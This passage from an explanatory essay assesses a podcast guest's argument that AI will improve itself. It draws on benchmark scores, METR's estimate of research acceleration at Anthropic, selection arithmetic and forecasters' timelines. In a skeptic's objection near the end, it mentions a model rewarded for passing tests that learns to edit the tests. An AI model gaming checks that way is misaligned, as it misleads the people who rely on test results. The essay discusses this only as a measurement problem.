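| Alexander Wissner-Gross | Cites "any intellectual task" a human can do, but prefers benchmarks to the term | General intelligence arrived "long ago"; 2020 or earlier, according to Diamandis | Unknown; he names no decisive score |
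| Salim Ismail | No agreed meaning; a form of intelligence that complements the human kind | Gives none | An agreed definition and a test, judging by his objection |
| Peter Diamandis | Unknown | Declared it "here" in October 2025; expects a blurred arrival | Unknown |

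## The evidence he cites and how well it holds

Dave Blundin has not given a year for AGI, but in episode #253 of Moonshots, from spring 2026, he explained how he thinks AI will come to improve itself. Much of his argument has held up. AI now speeds up AI research in at least one leading laboratory, with the clearest gains on tasks whose answers can be checked. Nobody has yet shown that AI can do the research without people, or that the speedup will keep growing.

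### The argument in #253

Blundin's argument has three steps:

1. Solving hard technical problems, such as those in the expert-level benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, is what triggers self-improvement.
2. Weak writing or humor is no obstacle, because better algorithms come from fast trial and error.
3. AI is already improving at this kind of work, since each new model is much better at designing his own neural network experiments.

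The second step is the strongest. In a typical experiment, a researcher changes one detail of how a network learns, trains a small version for an hour, and measures how well it predicts text it has never seen. If the error falls, the researcher keeps the change. An AI that could propose changes, write the code and read the results might run hundreds of these experiments while a person ran a few. This work doesn't require skills such as humor, so AI could speed up its own development while still being bad at many ordinary jobs.

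The first step is weaker because exam questions come already written, with known answers, while a researcher also has to decide which question is worth a month of work.

The third step depends on Blundin's private experience. Anyone who gives each new model the same kind of task has an informal benchmark and will probably notice real improvements. But listeners don't know how he judges the designs, and his experiments are presumably much smaller than a big laboratory's. In his favor, he doesn't report success at everything, as his remark to Elon Musk about circuit design shows.

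His views on computing power make the argument harder. Trial and error requires chips, and in May 2025 he predicted a severe shortage of them until at least 2028. If he is right, AI may soon propose far more experiments than anyone can run. Using AI for research is already expensive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) cites OpenAI's figures showing that the heaviest tenth of users among its own researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of AI agents each per day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. At that rate, one researcher would use about $1.75 million worth over 250 working days a year. Better software, such as the quantization Blundin once worked on, can ease the shortage.

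### A billion drafts

Blundin also has a thought experiment in which a model writes a piece a billion times and keeps the best version, but it is difficult to tell which version is best.

Suppose one draft in 1,000 is good. A batch of 10,000 drafts should then contain about 10 good ones, and it almost certainly contains at least one, since the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. But something still has to find a good draft. Suppose the selector is another model that passes every good draft and just 1% of the bad ones. About 100 of the 9,990 bad drafts get through along with the 10 good ones, so a draft picked at random from those 110 is good about 9% of the time.

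Writing more drafts doesn't improve the odds. With a billion drafts, about a million good ones and ten million bad ones would pass, so the chance of picking a good one would still be 9%. Having the selector rank the drafts instead of passing or failing them may not help either, because the top of a very long list tends to fill up with drafts that the selector overrates for features such as a confident tone or a neat ending.

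If a second selector had the same error rate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would pass only about one of the 100 remaining bad drafts, and the chance of picking a good draft would rise to 91%. But two models trained on similar text are likely to pass the same bad drafts, in which case the second check adds little.

This problem nearly disappears for mathematical proofs, because a program called a proof checker can verify every logical step and almost never accepts an invalid proof. If one attempt in a million works, a model can make ten million attempts and use the checker to find the valid ones. Code is a little harder to check, because a program can pass every test and still have a fault that nobody thought to test for. Prose is much harder, because only people can judge qualities such as whether a joke is good, and they can't read a billion attempts.

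AI research is closer to code than to prose because a computer can calculate a model's error on unseen text, so the arithmetic doesn't rule out Blundin's second step. The check is imperfect, since a change that helps a small network may do nothing for a large one, and among thousands of experiments a few will look good by luck. But researchers can repeat the promising ones at a larger scale.

Better models could also improve writing without a better selector, by producing good drafts more often. If one draft in ten were good instead of one in 1,000, about 92% of the drafts the same selector picked would be good. On that view, better prose comes from improving the model first, which fits Blundin's belief that weak writing won't hold AI back.

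### Humanity's Last Exam

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen very quickly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported a best score of 8% on the full set. Less than two years later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Some of the increase may come from tools such as a search engine, which make many questions easier, but they probably don't explain most of a 66-point gain.

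This supports Blundin's view that AI is getting much better at hard technical problems. It gives less support to the idea that solving them triggers self-improvement. He named no score at which self-improvement would start, so no exam result could count against the idea. If AI research sped up as exam scores rose, that wouldn't show that one caused the other, because models trained on more chips would get better at both.

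A better test is to look at the research itself, as Alexander Wissner-Gross's preference for measurement over debate would suggest.

### Whether AI has started to improve itself

In the same week as #253, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic also said it saw early signs of AI speeding up AI research.

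The best evidence since then comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

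METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

So something like what Blundin described does seem to be happening, but the estimate is rough. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The 1.4 figure could mean that the speedup is mostly Anthropic's, or that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and made the later rise look steeper.

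Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the details could help competitors. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Salvaggio calls METR's report commissioned, but METR says it took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. On balance, the evidence deserves a good deal of weight because METR could disclose when Anthropic removed something and its team had not expected to find a large speedup.

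Blundin could not have seen most of this from his own experiments, because he works with released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the released models alone could be consistent with steady progress apart from one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

Salvaggio reasonably asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. According to Anthropic figures cited by Patel, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That is a large increase in six months, but Claude still wasn't leading almost three quarters of the work. Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to the amount of code AI writes. If coding takes half of a researcher's week, making it instantaneous would at most double what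 the researcher gets done.

A single measured doubling of pace also isn't enough to show whether progress will keep accelerating in a runaway loop. If Anthropic's pace stayed at twice the old rate, three years would bring six years' worth of progress. If better models doubled the pace again each year, those three years would bring 14 years' worth (2 + 4 + 8). METR's staff saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

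### Where AI research needs judgment

METR also tests publicly available models, and its November results suggest where trial and error may fall short. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's widely shared chart of how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a person needs for it. In the earlier version, that length doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year.

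The models did much worse on the tasks in the update that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This is consistent with Blundin's report that each model designs his experiments better than the last, but it weakens his second step. A neural network experiment soon produces a number, so a poor design is easy to spot. A poor test of AI can also produce numbers, but it may take a thoughtful person to notice that they measure the wrong thing. Laboratories need someone to decide what to try and what counts as success. If AI can't do that, people will remain the slow part of the process however quickly the experiments run.

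### Schmidt's missing breakthrough

Eric Schmidt said in episode #206, in November 2025, that superintelligence probably needs another algorithmic breakthrough. He expected it to take longer than the three to four years that people in the industry were predicting, a view he called the "San Francisco consensus".

The Moonshots Podcast transcript gives two reasons. First, a mathematician who proves something can use it in the next proof, but AI systems at the time couldn't easily feed what they had worked out back into themselves. Second, training rewards a model for reaching a fixed objective, while creative people change the objective as they go. Schmidt considered brute force but rejected it because the number of combinations made the cost "insane" and electricity was already running short, an objection that applies directly to writing a billion drafts.

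Fei-Fei Li, who appeared with him, said that today's AI could not work out Newton's laws of motion from all our data on the movement of the stars.

One reply is that AI might find the missing breakthrough. Patel argues that deep learning has advanced for a decade and a half without much new theory. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Many researchers had already seen the value of its main ingredient, and an AI researcher he knows thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier. If breakthroughs often come from combining known ideas and testing the result, fast trial and error should find them.

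Schmidt also partly agreed with Blundin. He expected mathematics and software to improve fastest because computers can verify the answers, and he was right. Since then, OpenAI's AI has solved the Navier-Stokes problem, in 88 hours by Patel's account. Schmidt's remark about brute force looks too pessimistic for problems like that, but it may still be right about problems where nobody can write down the objective in advance.

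### Objections from skeptics

Patel, who hosts another technology podcast, answered some of his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Two of their objections also apply to Blundin's argument.

A reader who uses AI every day at work wrote that he saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and said that a model able to solve famous mathematical problems could not yet edit his videos. But his argument only requires AI to be good at AI research, because faster research would produce models better at everything else. This is essentially Blundin's point about humor, and it is a good answer. If it is correct, ordinary office workers might see little change until quite late.

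Cindy Wu raised the harder problem of defining a score that captures what people want before trying to improve it. A model can learn to get a high score without learning the skill. For example, a model rewarded for code that passes tests might learn to edit the tests. Wu thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into reliable measurements.

Patel replied that AI research already has good measurements, such as error on unseen text. He suggested others, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on text written by 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that improvements to learning methods tend to help with tasks beyond the ones they were designed for. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too.

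Wu's objection also concerns models' need for suitable training data. Patel answered with a study he had paid for, which compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress. But most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without being experts in anything else. An AI that could do their job could therefore also improve the data.

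Patel's answer is convincing for the early stage of training, where the goal is to predict text. It is weaker for skills that nobody knows how to score, and METR's finding that no AI-designed test was useful supports Wu. Models are currently much better at improving a measured result than at inventing a good measure.

### Forecasters outside the show

People who know all this evidence still disagree about dates. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind that autumn. His *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) is a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters, people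 with unusually good forecasting records.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI research fully automated | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, assuming it comes this century |
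| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, assuming it comes this century |

Differences between the milestones don't explain the whole spread. The panel's milestone is strict because a single occupation could delay it. If AI beat nearly all good professionals in 2032 but not good family-court judges until 2046, the date would be 2046. But Patel's milestone is at least as strict, since he requires AI to match the best experts, not just the top tenth, and his date is about 20 years earlier.

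Timing probably explains some of the difference. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's report and the Navier-Stokes solution. After that spring, Patel moved his estimate by several years, and some panelists might have done the same. Not all of them necessarily would, because the other forecasters have seen the newer evidence and still disagree.

Kokotajlo and Erdil are closer than the table suggests. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening, so someone with a late median can still think there is a serious chance of it happening early. Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Patel observes that both think the risk is high enough to need a plan. Erdil is the more cautious of the two, but his median is still ten years earlier than that of the panel's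 experts.

They disagree about whether better software would be enough if the number of chips stopped growing. Kokotajlo thinks AI researchers would probably still find ways to use the existing chips more efficiently, and that each improvement would help them find the next. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that this would continue for long.

Blundin explains how such a loop could start, but not how long it would last with a limited supply of chips, and he expects the supply to be very limited. Anthropic's pace over the next year or two should provide some evidence. Erdil would have good reason to move toward Kokotajlo's view if that pace rose from twice the old rate to four times without a matching increase in computing power, while Kokotajlo would have reason to move toward Erdil's if it stayed near twice the old rate.
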